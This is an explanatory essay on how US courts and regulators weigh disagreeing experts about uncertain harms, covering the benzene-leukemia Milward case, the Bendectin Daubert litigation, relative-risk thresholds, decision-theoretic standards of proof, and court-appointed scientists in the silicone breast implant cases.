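# How courts and regulators handle credentialed experts who disagree about speculative harms

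## What the law must decide when experts disagree

Judges and regulators, who are rarely scientists themselves, often have to rule on whether a drug, a chemical or a new technology is dangerous when qualified scientists disagree. They cannot always wait for the science to settle, because a court has to enter judgment for one side and an agency that postpones a rule leaves the product on sale. Most of the law on this problem grew out of disputes over medicines and industrial chemicals. Lawyers and legislators now face it again with unprecedented harms, including those that some researchers expect from advanced artificial intelligence.

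A Massachusetts lawsuit shows the difficulty. Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician, worked for about thirty years with products containing the solvent benzene. In 2004 doctors diagnosed him with acute promyelocytic leukemia (APL), a rare blood cancer, and he and his wife later sued the companies that had made or supplied the products. Experts largely agreed that benzene causes acute myeloid leukemia, the wider family to which APL belongs, but they disagreed about APL itself. The Milwards' expert, Martyn Smith, a toxicologist with more than 215 peer-reviewed articles, concluded that benzene can cause APL. The companies' expert, the epidemiologist David Garabrant, reviewed the same population studies and concluded that Smith had miscalculated. Garabrant thought Smith should have compared benzene workers with the general population instead of with other workers. Smith answered that APL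 was more common among the benzene workers in either comparison.

A larger study could hardly settle the dispute because the disease is so rare. About 3.5 people in 100,000 develop acute myeloid leukemia each year, and only 5 to 10 percent of them have APL. Smith estimated that researchers would need hundreds of thousands of heavily exposed workers and as many unexposed ones. The trial judge heard four days of testimony, found Garabrant convincing and barred Smith from testifying at trial, which ended the case. Chief Judge Lynch reversed him on appeal in *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products Group, Inc* (2011). She wrote that both experts had evidence and sound reasoning behind them, and that in that situation "the question of who is right is a question for the jury."

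### Four separate questions

Lynch ruled on admissibility, which is whether a judge lets evidence be heard at trial, and not on whether benzene causes APL. Under Rule 702, the US federal rule on expert testimony, trial judges screen experts for reliability before a jury hears them, a task known as gatekeeping. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in a manual for federal judges, explains that the side offering an expert must show that the expert's methods are, more likely than not, reliable and reliably applied. The judge may not choose between two reliable theories, so experts who contradict each other can both be admissible. How strictly judges should apply this standard is disputed. The manual treats Lynch's ruling favourably, and Tortini's *Reference Manual’s Chapter on Expert Witness Testimony Admissibility*, a post on a lawyer's blog, calls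 that coverage biased.

The law must also decide who has to prove the point. The side with the burden of proof loses if the matter stays in doubt. In an injury suit that side is normally the plaintiff, but legislatures can place the burden elsewhere. In the United States, for example, a company must show regulators that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, so an unresolved disagreement among scientists counts against the company.

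The standard of proof sets how sure the decision-maker must be. Courts seldom express it as a number, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives the usual numerical readings. Most civil cases require a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning a probability above 0.5. "Clear and convincing evidence", which courts require for decisions such as committing someone to a hospital against their will, corresponds to perhaps 0.75 or 0.8. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, corresponds to about 0.95. Because the civil standard is lower, O.J. Simpson could win his criminal trial for murder and lose the civil suit that a victim's family brought.

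The preponderance standard applies twice in an injury case, which causes much confusion. The judge applies it to the reliability of the expert's method, and the jury later applies it to the truth of the claim. A judge can therefore admit testimony from an expert she thinks is probably wrong.

The standard of review determines how closely a court re-examines an earlier decision. Appeals judges consider pure questions of law afresh, but they overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error and give the judge considerable leeway on judgment calls. Courts also defer to US agencies on scientific findings. They generally ask whether the agency had substantial evidence and gave a reasoned explanation, rather than redo the science. A court can therefore uphold an agency's conclusion that its judges doubt, and two agencies can lawfully draw opposite conclusions from the same studies.

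### Past injuries, future harms and regulation

The answers to these questions depend heavily on the kind of proceeding. In a suit for damages, someone is already ill, and the plaintiff has to show that the defendant's product more likely than not caused the illness.

A plaintiff who wants to stop a future harm asks for an injunction, a court order forbidding the activity. Because the harm has not happened yet, the parties argue about how likely and how grave it would be. US judges generally expect the plaintiff to show that the harm is likely and that money could not repair it afterwards, and they weigh the hardship an order would impose on the other side. The plaintiff must also have standing, meaning a real injury of their own that the court could remedy. If the danger is still in the future and threatens everyone equally, a court can dismiss the suit for lack of standing before hearing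 any expert testimony.

Regulators look forward too, but they need not identify a victim. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014) quotes Judge Jack Weinstein, who wrote in the 1980s that an agency may restrict a toxic substance "despite a very low probability of any causal relationship", while a plaintiff in court must show a probability above 50 percent. In a 1996 case that Lynch discusses, another federal appeals court rejected experts who had borrowed their method from regulators, partly because agencies work preventively and reasonably accept a lower threshold of proof. That threshold depends on the statute. European law goes further with its precautionary principle, under which authorities may, or must, act against a serious possible harm before scientists have established it. An agency's ban therefore doesn't prove that the chemical hurt any particular person,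 so a manufacturer can win in court even if the ban was justified.

### General causation, specific causation and relative risk

Injury suits over toxic substances involve two questions of causation: whether a substance can cause a given harm in people at all (general causation), and whether it caused the harm in a particular person (specific causation). Relative risk connects the two. It is the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people.

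*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) gives judges a worked example in which researchers follow 100 people exposed to an agent and 200 people who are not. After a year, 40 of the exposed and 20 of the unexposed have the disease. The rates are 0.4 and 0.1, so the relative risk is 4.0. If the agent had no effect, about 10 of the exposed people would be expected to have the disease. The 30 extra cases are evidence of general causation, provided that chance, bias or some other difference between the groups does not explain them. If one of the 40 sues, nobody can tell whether hers is one of the 30 extra cases or one of the 10 expected anyway, but on these figures the probability that the agent made her ill is 30/40, or 75 percent.

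For any relative risk (RR) above 1, the share of cases among exposed people that is attributable to the exposure is (RR − 1)/RR. This share exceeds one half exactly when RR exceeds 2, which is why many courts look for a doubling of the risk.

| Relative risk | Exposed cases for every 10 expected anyway | Extra cases | Share due to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 14 | 4 | 29% |
| 2.0 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
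| 4.0 | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| 10.0 | 100 | 90 | 90% |

The bottom row roughly matches the risk of lung cancer in people who smoke 10 to 20 cigarettes a day. The top row matches a Chinese study in Smith's evidence, which found a 40 percent higher risk of APL in benzene workers. (The First Circuit's errata sheet, *Milward, et al v. Acuity Specialty Products, et al* (2011), added that the increase Smith saw in the population studies was not statistically significant, so chance could readily account for it.) Even if the 40 percent figure is exactly right and benzene does cause APL, a worker with no other evidence would fail on specific causation, because 10 of every 14 benzene workers with APL would have developed it anyway. At a relative risk slightly above 2, the injustice is instead to the company, which pays for nearly twice the disease it caused.

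Green and colleagues qualify this arithmetic in several ways. It holds only if the plaintiff resembles the people in the study. An average relative risk of about 1.5 may combine a fivefold risk in a tenth of the population with almost no added risk in the rest. Causes can also multiply each other's effects. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer about 10 times and asbestos about 5 times, but together they raise it 50 to 60 times. Evidence about the individual can also change the threshold. If genes account for half of the background cases and a test rules them out for this plaintiff, a relative risk above 1.5 is enough.

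The Milwards lost on specific causation. Their next expert, the physician Sheila Butler, compared Milward's estimated exposure of 25.6 ppm-years with the published studies. One ppm-year is a working year spent in air averaging one part per million of benzene. Some studies found a raised risk from about 8 ppm-years and others found none below 40, so the answer depended on which studies she relied on. Butler acknowledged that the studies conflicted but said she did not intend to weigh them. She had also ruled out other causes such as smoking, but this proves little because 70 to 80 percent of APL cases have no known cause. In *Milward v. Rust-Oleum Corporation*, Chief Judge Howard (2016) upheld her exclusion and the judgment for Rust-Oleum, the last remaining defendant, so the question that Lynch had reserved for a jury never reached one in that company's case.

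### Hazard and risk

Butler's main theory was that no level of benzene is safe. Such arguments depend on the difference between hazard, the capacity to do harm, and risk, which also includes how likely and how large the harm is at real exposures. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) divides the work along these lines, with toxicologists studying whether an agent causes an effect and at what dose, and exposure scientists estimating the dose people received.

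Suppose a vapour causes one extra cancer in every 100 people who breathe it at 10 parts per million throughout their working lives. A factory with 500 workers exposed at that level can expect five extra cancers. A nearby town of 50,000 people breathes the same vapour at 0.001 parts per million. If harm falls in proportion to dose, each resident's risk is one in a million, and the whole town can expect 0.05 extra cancers. The hazard is the same in both places, but experts who agree on it may still disagree about whether harm falls in proportion to dose. There may be a level below which the vapour does no harm, and studies of heavily exposed workers or animals often cannot show whether there is.

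### The cost of being wrong

Decision theory gives a reason for demanding more certainty in some proceedings than in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets the argument out for trials, and it carries over to regulation. Let p be the probability that the harm is real. Let C_fp be the cost of acting needlessly (a false positive) and C_fn the cost of failing to act when the harm is real (a false negative). Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. The expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_fn. Acting is the cheaper course when

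p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp

and, rearranged, when

**p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)**

If acting needlessly and failing to act when needed are equally bad, the probability threshold for acting is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. This is the civil standard, and it suits disputes over money, where wrongly paying a sum and wrongly being denied it are about equally bad. If failing to act is 99 times as bad as acting needlessly, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01, and an official should act on anything above a one percent chance. The threshold is higher in criminal law, where wrongful action is the worse error. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9.

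This short formula leaves out the costs of correct decisions. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, derives a longer formula that includes them and shows that it reduces to the short one when they are zero. In regulation they usually aren't zero, since a chimney filter costs the same whether or not the smoke is harmful. The short formula still works if C_fn counts only the net loss from inaction. If a filter costs 1 and prevents harm worth 100, going without it when the smoke is harmful costs 99 more than fitting it, so the threshold is 0.01. If the filter prevents only half the harm, the net loss is 49 and the threshold doubles to 0.02.

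Courts do not run this calculation case by case. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, points out that the same criminal standard applies to war crimes and petty theft, though errors in the two do very different amounts of harm. Always following the formula is also morally objectionable. Günther notes that a threshold below one half would require judges to convict some defendants they think are probably innocent. This objection seems decisive in criminal trials but much weaker against safety rules, which accuse nobody.

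The formula's most serious assumption is that somebody knows p, the chance of harm. Suppose one expert puts it at 0.001 and another at 0.1. If failing to act would be just as bad as acting needlessly, their disagreement doesn't affect the decision, because both figures are far below the threshold of 0.5. If failing to act would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01, which lies between the two estimates, so the decision depends on which expert is right. Averaging the estimates doesn't settle the matter, because different averages give different results. The ordinary average is about 0.05, which favors acting, while the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures multiplied together) is 0.01, exactly at the threshold. The problem gets worse as the stakes rise. If failing to act would be 999,999 times as bad as acting needlessly, the threshold is one in a million, and there are few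 subjects on which evidence can distinguish one in a million from one in ten million. The formula also assumes that the official must decide immediately, although officials can often order more tests first.

### Two meanings of "speculative"

Lawyers call a claim speculative for two reasons. One is that it is weakly supported. In this sense, a judge may exclude "wholly speculative" testimony even about events long past. The National Academies describe a suit over a cabin that had burned down, where only the cause of the fire was in doubt. The trial judge dismissed a fire investigator's explanation as speculative, and an appeals court reversed him for weighing the evidence himself.

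At other times they mean that the harm has not happened yet. The evidence for such a harm can still be excellent. Some of today's smokers will develop lung cancer over the next twenty years, and few predictions in medicine are more reliable. Milward's leukemia, by contrast, had plainly occurred, but its cause was disputed.

A kind of harm that has never occurred is speculative in the second sense by definition, and it is hard to keep it from being speculative in the first sense too. Experts can't calculate a relative risk without an exposed group that has fallen ill. They have to estimate p from theory, experiments on something smaller, or analogy with other cases, and they can disagree about each of these without misreading a study.

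## Bendectin and the judge as gatekeeper

Most US law on screening experts comes from lawsuits over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Doctors prescribed it to about 17.5 million pregnant American women from 1957 to 1982, according to the appeals ruling in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1995). About one child in 1,000 is born with a limb reduction defect, meaning arms, legs, fingers or toes that did not develop fully, even if the mother never took the drug. At that rate, roughly 17,500 children from 17.5 million pregnancies would have such a defect. Thousands of families would therefore have had a reason to suspect Bendectin even if it were harmless, and many sued the manufacturer, Merrell Dow.

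Two of the children, Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller, sued with their parents in California. Justice Harry Blackmun described the evidence on each side in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993). The company relied on Steven Lamm, a physician and epidemiologist who had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients. None of the studies had found that Bendectin causes malformations. The plaintiffs accepted this account of the literature but produced eight experts who disagreed with its conclusion. One headed the section of California's health department that investigates the causes of birth defects, and another had spent more than a decade studying how chemicals affect limb development.

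Some of the eight relied on test-tube and animal studies that linked Bendectin to malformations. Others cited its structural similarity to substances known to cause birth defects. The epidemiologists reanalysed data from the published human studies and reported an association that the original researchers had not. All this evidence had weaknesses. A drug that harms animal fetuses may not harm human ones, and similar molecules can behave differently in the body. Researchers who reanalyse finished studies can also, even unintentionally, select the subset of the data in which an association appears.

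### From general acceptance to *Daubert*

The trial judge applied a test from *Frye v. United States* (1923). In that case an appeals court in Washington refused to admit the results of an early lie detector based on blood pressure, because the technique lacked "general acceptance" among physiologists and psychologists. Most American courts followed *Frye* for the next seventy years. The test was easy for judges to apply because they could, as the National Academies put it, essentially count heads in the relevant field. But an expert with a sound new method had to wait until colleagues accepted it. In the Bendectin case the judge held that, with so much human data available, animal and chemical evidence could not prove causation. He excluded the reanalyses because nobody had published or peer-reviewed them.

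The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 1993. All nine justices agreed that the Federal Rules of Evidence, which took effect in 1975 and do not mention general acceptance, had displaced *Frye*. Seven also told trial judges to check the reliability of scientific testimony themselves. At the time, Rule 702 referred to "scientific, technical, or other specialized knowledge", and Blackmun reasoned that an opinion is scientific knowledge only if the expert reached it by scientific methods.

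Blackmun suggested five factors for judges to consider but declined to call them a checklist. The first is whether anyone can test the theory, and whether anyone has. He drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. The second is peer review and publication, because outside reviewers may catch mistakes. Publication is not compulsory, since sound new ideas sometimes go unpublished and some questions are too narrow to interest a journal. For a particular technique, judges should also consider its error rate and whether standards control its use. The fifth factor is general acceptance, and a judge may be sceptical of a well-known technique that has won little support.

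The testimony must also "fit" the dispute. In Blackmun's example, an astronomer's knowledge of the moon's phases can help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark, but not whether someone behaved irrationally that night, unless there is good evidence that a full moon has that effect.

Blackmun told judges to examine experts' methods, not their conclusions. He expected cross-examination and opposing evidence to expose weaknesses in "shaky but admissible" testimony. The National Academies note that some lower courts took this phrase as an instruction to admit shaky testimony, although he was describing evidence that had already passed the judge's test. Chief Justice Rehnquist agreed that *Frye* no longer applied but objected that the majority was asking judges to become "amateur scientists". He said he did not know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its "falsifiability".

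### The demand for a doubled risk

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which ruled against the children again in 1995. Judge Alex Kozinski observed that he and his colleagues were largely untrained in science and no match for the witnesses they had to judge. Two of the new factors were hard to apply because most of the experts had reinterpreted other people's studies, and it made little sense to ask for the error rate of a reinterpretation.

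Kozinski therefore added his own question of whether the experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit. Researchers who publish their findings before any lawyer contacts them cannot easily tailor those findings to a client. None of the plaintiffs' experts claimed to have studied Bendectin's effect on limbs before lawyers hired them, and after more than a decade of litigation none had published on it, though one had written 125 papers on other work.

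Kozinski was inclined to give all but one of the plaintiffs' experts another chance to show that their methods were sound, because they had written their statements while *Frye* was still the law. The exception had declared that Bendectin caused these particular children's defects without explaining how he had ruled out other causes. The others' testimony failed on fit instead. California law required proof that Bendectin had more likely than not caused the injuries, and Kozinski held that plaintiffs relying on statistics therefore had to show a relative risk above 2. Limb defects occur in one birth per 1,000 anyway, so the plaintiffs needed evidence of more than two per 1,000 among children whose mothers took the drug.

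At exactly two per 1,000, the formula (RR − 1)/RR would attribute half of those children's defects to the drug, and the plaintiffs needed more than half. None of their epidemiologists claimed that Bendectin more than doubled the risk, and most of their other experts said only that it was "capable of causing" defects. Kozinski refused the plaintiffs a second chance on this point because their experts would have had to change their conclusions, and changing them to win a case would suggest that the experts had not reached them scientifically.

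Kozinski conceded in a footnote that the rule would produce unjust results. If Bendectin had raised the risk by half, it would have caused about 8,750 extra limb defects among 17.5 million births, and none of those children could have won on the statistics alone. The published studies gave no sign of such an effect. Kozinski thought it would also be unfair to pay every exposed child, since the drug would have injured only a minority of them. He left the states to choose between these two kinds of unfairness.

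### Objections to the doubled-risk rule

The formula counts extra cases, which can be fewer than the people harmed. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes confusing the two as a common fallacy. Courts treat an exposure as a cause if the disease would otherwise not have happened, or would have happened later. Suppose that 10 of every 100 unexposed people develop a certain cancer by age 75, against 14 of every 100 exposed people. The formula attributes 4 of the 14 cases, or 29 percent, to the exposure. But the exposure might also have made the other 10 people fall ill at 60 instead of 70. It would then have harmed all 14, and the right figure would be 100 percent.

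Green and colleagues point out that birth defects cannot be brought forward in this way, so this objection does not help the Bendectin plaintiffs, but another might. If a drug causes 10 defects and prevents 5 of the 10 that would have occurred anyway, 15 remain. The relative risk is 1.5 and the formula gives one third, although the drug caused two thirds of the cases. For reasons like these, *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, treats the formula's result as a minimum. A relative risk above 2 can show that causation is more likely than not, provided the plaintiff resembles the people studied, but a lower figure alone does not show the reverse. Kozinski therefore went too far when he said that a relative risk below 2 "tends to disprove legal causation".

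Other critics think the formula is too generous. Many statisticians refuse to assign a probability to a single past event. Green and colleagues illustrate this with a ball drawn from a box in which 60 percent of the balls are blue, then hidden behind a screen. On the strict view, the hidden ball is either blue or not, and the 60 percent describes only the box. Some epidemiologists also distrust weak associations in observational studies, because a small undetected bias can produce them. A few would want a relative risk of 3 before taking such a result seriously. However, this is a reason to doubt general causation, and it applies whether or not anyone sues.

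Some courts require a relative risk above 2, but in 2002 a federal court in New Jersey declined to treat the figure as a "password" and weighed it alongside the other evidence. Kozinski himself allowed that a plaintiff could combine a lower figure with evidence about her own case, such as proof that she had never been exposed to another known cause, but the Bendectin plaintiffs had not tried to do this.

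### *Joiner*, *Kumho Tire* and the text of Rule 702

Blackmun's distinction between methods and conclusions lasted four years. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), experts proposed to testify that industrial chemicals called PCBs had promoted the plaintiff's lung cancer. They relied partly on a study in which infant mice developed a different cancer, a result nobody had reproduced in adult mice or other species. They also cited four studies of people. Two found no statistically significant link, one did not mention PCBs, and the subjects of the fourth had also been exposed to other carcinogens. The trial judge excluded their testimony.

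The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts. It found too great an "analytical gap" between the studies and the conclusion, which the experts had connected only by their own word, and it said that conclusions and methodology "are not entirely distinct from one another." If an expert uses a respectable method but reaches a conclusion no colleague would, the judge may suspect that the expert has misapplied the method. The Court also held that appeals judges should reverse a decision to admit or exclude an expert only for abuse of discretion. Two trial judges can therefore reach opposite decisions about the same expert and both be upheld.

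Two Ninth Circuit decisions show what can justify an expert's conclusion that goes beyond the available studies. In *Lust v. Merrell Dow* (1996), an expert argued that because the fertility drug Clomid was linked to some birth defects, it had also caused a different one. The court upheld his exclusion because he could not show that even a minority of specialists reasoned this way. Two years later, it reinstated the testimony of an expert who blamed a collagen injection for a woman's lupus. No study had linked the product to lupus, but studies had shown that it makes the body produce antibodies characteristic of the disease.

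*Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) extended gatekeeping to experts who rely on experience instead of science. An engineer blamed a burst tire on a manufacturing or design defect after ruling out misuse with his own four-part test. He had discounted signs that indicated poor inflation under that test. The Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony. It said judges may use or ignore any of the *Daubert* factors as the subject requires, but the expert must show "the same level of intellectual rigor" in court as in ordinary professional work.

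A 2000 amendment wrote these decisions into Rule 702. Since then, expert testimony has had to rest on "sufficient facts or data" and come from "reliable principles and methods" that the expert has applied reliably to the case. Many judges still treated thin data or careless application as matters for the jury. A 2023 amendment requires the side offering the expert to show "the court" that the testimony "more likely than not" meets these conditions, though appeals courts have disagreed about how much this changed.

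The 2023 version also addresses overstatement by requiring that the opinion reflect "a reliable application" of the method. In one criminal case, for example, an expert gave a precise location for a defendant's phone when the technology could identify only a general area. Some criticisms still go to the jury. If an expert has enough data to support an opinion, her failure to read every study affects only how much weight the opinion deserves.

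### Judging the evidence as a whole

Justice Stevens, dissenting in part in *Joiner*, accused the majority of taking the studies one at a time and rejecting each because it did not prove the case on its own. The experts had relied on all the studies together, along with the plaintiff's medical records and interviews with him. Stevens defended this "weight of the evidence" approach as legitimate science, and the majority did not directly answer him.

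A numerical example illustrates his point. Suppose a scientist initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a chemical causes a disease, which is odds of 1 to 9. She obtains three independent results, each three times as likely if the chemical is harmful as if it is harmless, so each result triples the odds. One alone brings them to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent, and a judge who examined the results separately would find each one inadequate. Together they bring the odds to 27 to 9, or 75 percent. But if all three results come from the same contaminated samples, they count as only one, and the probability is still 25 percent. The method therefore depends on whether the expert has noticed such overlaps and included the results that suggest the chemical is harmless.

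In *Milward v. Acuity* (2011), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Boston, adopted Stevens's view and reinstated the toxicologist Martyn Smith's testimony about benzene and acute promyelocytic leukemia. Chief Judge Lynch explained that the scientist identifies an association between an exposure and a disease, lists the plausible explanations, and ranks them. The scientist then looks for further evidence to separate the stronger explanations from the weaker, considers everything relevant, and uses professional judgment to choose the best one. The trial judge had reasoned that if no single line of evidence supported causation, the total could not either. Lynch held that this was a mistake, particularly for a disease too rare for large studies.

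Outsiders can't easily check the final step, professional judgment, and courts have differed over how much of it to accept. Green and colleagues describe a Texas case from 2000 that resembles *Milward*. Studies had tied benzene to leukemia in general, but there was little evidence about the plaintiff's type. The court excluded his expert for failing to show that the different leukemias develop through similar mechanisms. In a 2017 case about the antidepressant Zoloft, another federal appeals court accepted that weighing all the evidence is a reliable method in principle, but upheld the exclusion of a statistician who had not applied his techniques reliably or adequately explained how they supported his conclusion. This demand seems right, because a judge doesn't have to decide who is right about the drug to check whether an expert has treated favourable and unfavourable studies alike.

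### Whether judges can do the work

In the best-known study of judges as gatekeepers, *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges. The judges overwhelmingly approved of the role, but only 5 percent clearly understood falsifiability and only 4 percent clearly understood error rate. They gave more weight to general acceptance, the one factor they knew from *Frye*. Judges may do better in a real case, where both sides' lawyers and experts explain the science to them. But after a full hearing on a diet supplement, one federal judge said he did not "pretend to know enough" to keep the witnesses out. An appeals court ruled in 2005 that he had abdicated his role by leaving the question to the jury.

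The Supreme Court's own opinions may be part of the problem. Beyea and Berger (2001), in *Scientific Misconceptions Among Daubert Gatekeepers*, argue that the three decisions describe science inconsistently, in some passages as an imperfect process for refining theories and in others as certain knowledge reached by formal logic. Philosophers and historians abandoned the second view long ago, but Beyea and Berger expect untrained judges to adopt it because it is still common in the wider culture. A judge who adopts it will tend to see ordinary scientific judgment as a defect.

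Judges became stricter. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed judges about their most recent civil trial involving experts. In 1991, 25 percent said they had excluded or limited some of the expert testimony, and in 1998, 41 percent did. Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill of the RAND Corporation examined 399 federal opinions from 1980 to 1999 and found that the share of challenged evidence judges rejected as unreliable rose after *Daubert*. It later fell, perhaps because lawyers had stopped offering their weakest experts.

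None of these figures shows whether judges excluded the right experts. The formal test may also matter less than the publicity around it. Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon, in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?* (2005), looked at how often defendants moved cases from state to federal court, where *Daubert* applies. If defendants believed *Daubert* protected them better, they should have moved cases more often in states that still used *Frye*, but the state's test made no detectable difference to how often they did.

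### Whom the gate protects

The main argument for gatekeeping is that trials misrepresent the balance of scientific opinion. In the Bendectin case, the children had eight experts and the company relied chiefly on one, yet Kozinski could not find any scientist outside the litigation who had concluded that the drug causes limb defects. If only ten of a thousand qualified scientists hold a view, a lawyer can still choose an expert from those ten, and scientific opinion will look evenly divided to jurors.

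Judge Richard Posner complained in 1996 of "the hiring of reputable scientists, impressively credentialed, to testify for a fee" to conclusions they would not reach in their normal work. In the case before him, standard tests on a dead man's lung tissue had found none of the asbestos used in one brand's cigarette filters. His family's lawyers then hired a specialist in building materials, who heated the tissue as he would a brick and reported finding the asbestos.

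Mistaken verdicts also affect people outside the courtroom. Merrell Dow stopped making Bendectin in 1983, citing the cost of the lawsuits, and pregnant American women lost a drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still considered acceptable. The FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. Appellate review, like gatekeeping, can protect against such errors. In 1989, four years before *Daubert*, an appeals court overturned a jury's verdict against Merrell Dow because the evidence of causation was too weak.

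The opposing argument starts from the burden of proof. Kozinski noted that the company "wasn't required to produce any evidence at all", because the children had to prove causation. The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* says that plaintiffs who lose their expert on a crucial issue cannot win and usually never reach a jury. Defendants who lose an expert may still win, so strict screening hurts plaintiffs more even if judges apply it equally.

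The imbalance is greatest when there has been little research. In *Porter v. Whitehall* (1993), a man with no other recorded health problems took about thirty ibuprofen tablets for a broken toe and within a month had irreversible kidney failure. No study had linked the drug to his condition, and the court rejected his experts because the timing alone proved nothing. The ruling was scientifically correct, but the first victims of a harmful product will usually face the same problem. They can rarely pay for a large study, and if they do, judges may discount it as research done for a lawsuit. The manufacturer has little reason to investigate. *Guarding the Gate*, a law review article, contrasts this with drug approval, where the burden of proof is on the manufacturer.

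Bendectin is a poor precedent for cases about little-studied harms. Gross, in *Substance and Form in Scientific Evidence*, called *Daubert* on its face about as easy a case as the Supreme Court gets. It looked easy because the plaintiffs were contradicting a large body of human studies, whereas Porter had no research to contradict. Kozinski recognized part of this difference when he wrote that work may go unpublished because it is too recent or of too little general interest. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit faulted a trial judge for relying too heavily on the lack of publication and independent research in a case about a rare disease.

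Blackmun had accepted from the start that gatekeeping would sometimes keep juries from hearing "authentic insights and innovations". He reasoned that scientists can revise their conclusions indefinitely, while courts must settle disputes "finally and quickly". But a plaintiff who loses because the studies do not yet exist generally cannot sue again once they do.

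## Silicone breast implants and court-appointed scientists

Researchers had studied Bendectin extensively in people by the time federal judges ruled on the experts in those cases. But in the silicone breast implant litigation, juries awarded millions of dollars and manufacturers promised billions before the first large study appeared.

Surgeons began using silicone breast implants in 1962, but Congress did not give the FDA power to review medical devices until 1976. Because implants were already on sale by then, they stayed on the market until the agency demanded proof of safety. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999), a review Congress requested, 1.5 to 1.8 million American women had implants by 1997. Some developed connective tissue diseases such as lupus, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. Others had fatigue, aches and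 other symptoms that fitted no recognised disease. As in the Bendectin cases, some would have fallen ill anyway, but here nobody yet knew whether women with implants fell ill more often than other women.

Frontline's *Chronology of Silicone Breast Implants* reports that in 1984 a San Francisco jury found that implants had caused Maria Stern's autoimmune disease and awarded her about $1.7 million. It also reports that in 1991 another jury awarded Mariann Hopkins $7.3 million against Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer. Most of this second sum had little to do with medical causation. EBSCO's *Silicone breast implant cases* attributes $6.5 million of it to the jury's wish to punish the company for concealing leaks and unfavourable animal tests.

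The FDA concluded in 1991 that the manufacturers' data did not show whether the implants were safe or harmful. The manufacturers had the burden of proof, so in 1992 the agency restricted the implants to women having breast reconstruction. Its advisers said that nobody had established a link to autoimmune disease, but the number of individual suits against Dow Corning rose from 137 at the end of 1991 to 19,092 three years later.

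In March 1994 the manufacturers completed a settlement worth about $4.25 billion, which would pay women with listed illnesses without requiring them to prove that implants were the cause. About 440,000 women registered. In June the Mayo Clinic published the first large study and found no increased risk, but it covered only 749 women with implants, too few to rule out a near tripling of connective tissue disease. Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in May 1995, a month before a larger Harvard study of nurses also found no increase. By the end of that year the company had won eight of its fifteen trials, lost six and split one, but with some 20,000 suits against it, it could be ruined even if it won most of its trials.

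### Technical advisers in Oregon

Judge Sam Pointer of Alabama managed the federal implant cases before trial. In 1996 he returned about 70 of them to Oregon, where the manufacturers asked Judge Robert Jones to exclude the plaintiffs' experts on causation. Jones explained in *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1996) that he appointed four scientists to help him apply *Daubert*. Courts usually appoint experts under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, which lets both sides question them as witnesses. Jones wanted private advice more than testimony, so he relied instead on a court's inherent power to seek technical help.

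*Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001), a study for the Federal Judicial Center, describes how hard it was to find neutral experts. Jones gave the task to a biochemist who was his first cousin, and the lawyers did not object. Most of Oregon's rheumatologists, the doctors who treat connective tissue disease, had endorsed a newspaper article denying any link between implants and disease, so the cousin had to find a rheumatologist in Seattle.

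The parties' experts testified for four days in August 1996, and the advisers could question them. Three advisers found little scientific support for the plaintiffs' experts. The fourth, the epidemiologist Merwyn Greenlick, generally thought that the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had reasoned as epidemiologists normally do. Despite Greenlick's view, Jones excluded their testimony. He considered it unreliable, and he held that none of the 16 studies they cited showed a relative risk high enough to meet the legal threshold for proving causation in Oregon. He read Oregon law on this point much as Kozinski had read California's.

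Jones postponed the effect of his ruling until a national panel had reported. The cases settled, so no appeals court reviewed what he had done.

### How the National Science Panel worked

A manufacturer had suggested a national panel in 1994, and Pointer had refused. Two years later the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for one, because they feared that local panels like Oregon's would defeat them court by court. One lawyer called the national panel "our last chance to keep the right to jury trials alive." The manufacturers now objected, but Pointer went ahead with it under Rule 706.

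Six people chose the scientists: a law professor, a mathematician, a physicist with a law degree and three physicians. Over six months they spoke to hundreds of researchers by telephone. They wanted active scientists, preferably full professors, who could explain their work to laypeople and had no stated position on implants. Anyone who had studied implants was ineligible. Candidates also had to sign a questionnaire about their investments, research funding, past testimony and public statements, and about relatives and colleagues with ties to the parties. One man reported no conflicts by telephone but then declined to sign and disclosed that six months earlier he had received a five-figure sum for testifying for a manufacturer.

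Pointer had invited the selectors to submit up to three names for each field. They submitted one per field, and he accepted all four: Betty Diamond (immunology), Barbara Hulka (epidemiology), Nancy Kerkvliet (toxicology) and Peter Tugwell (rheumatology). Each had declined at least once before agreeing to serve.

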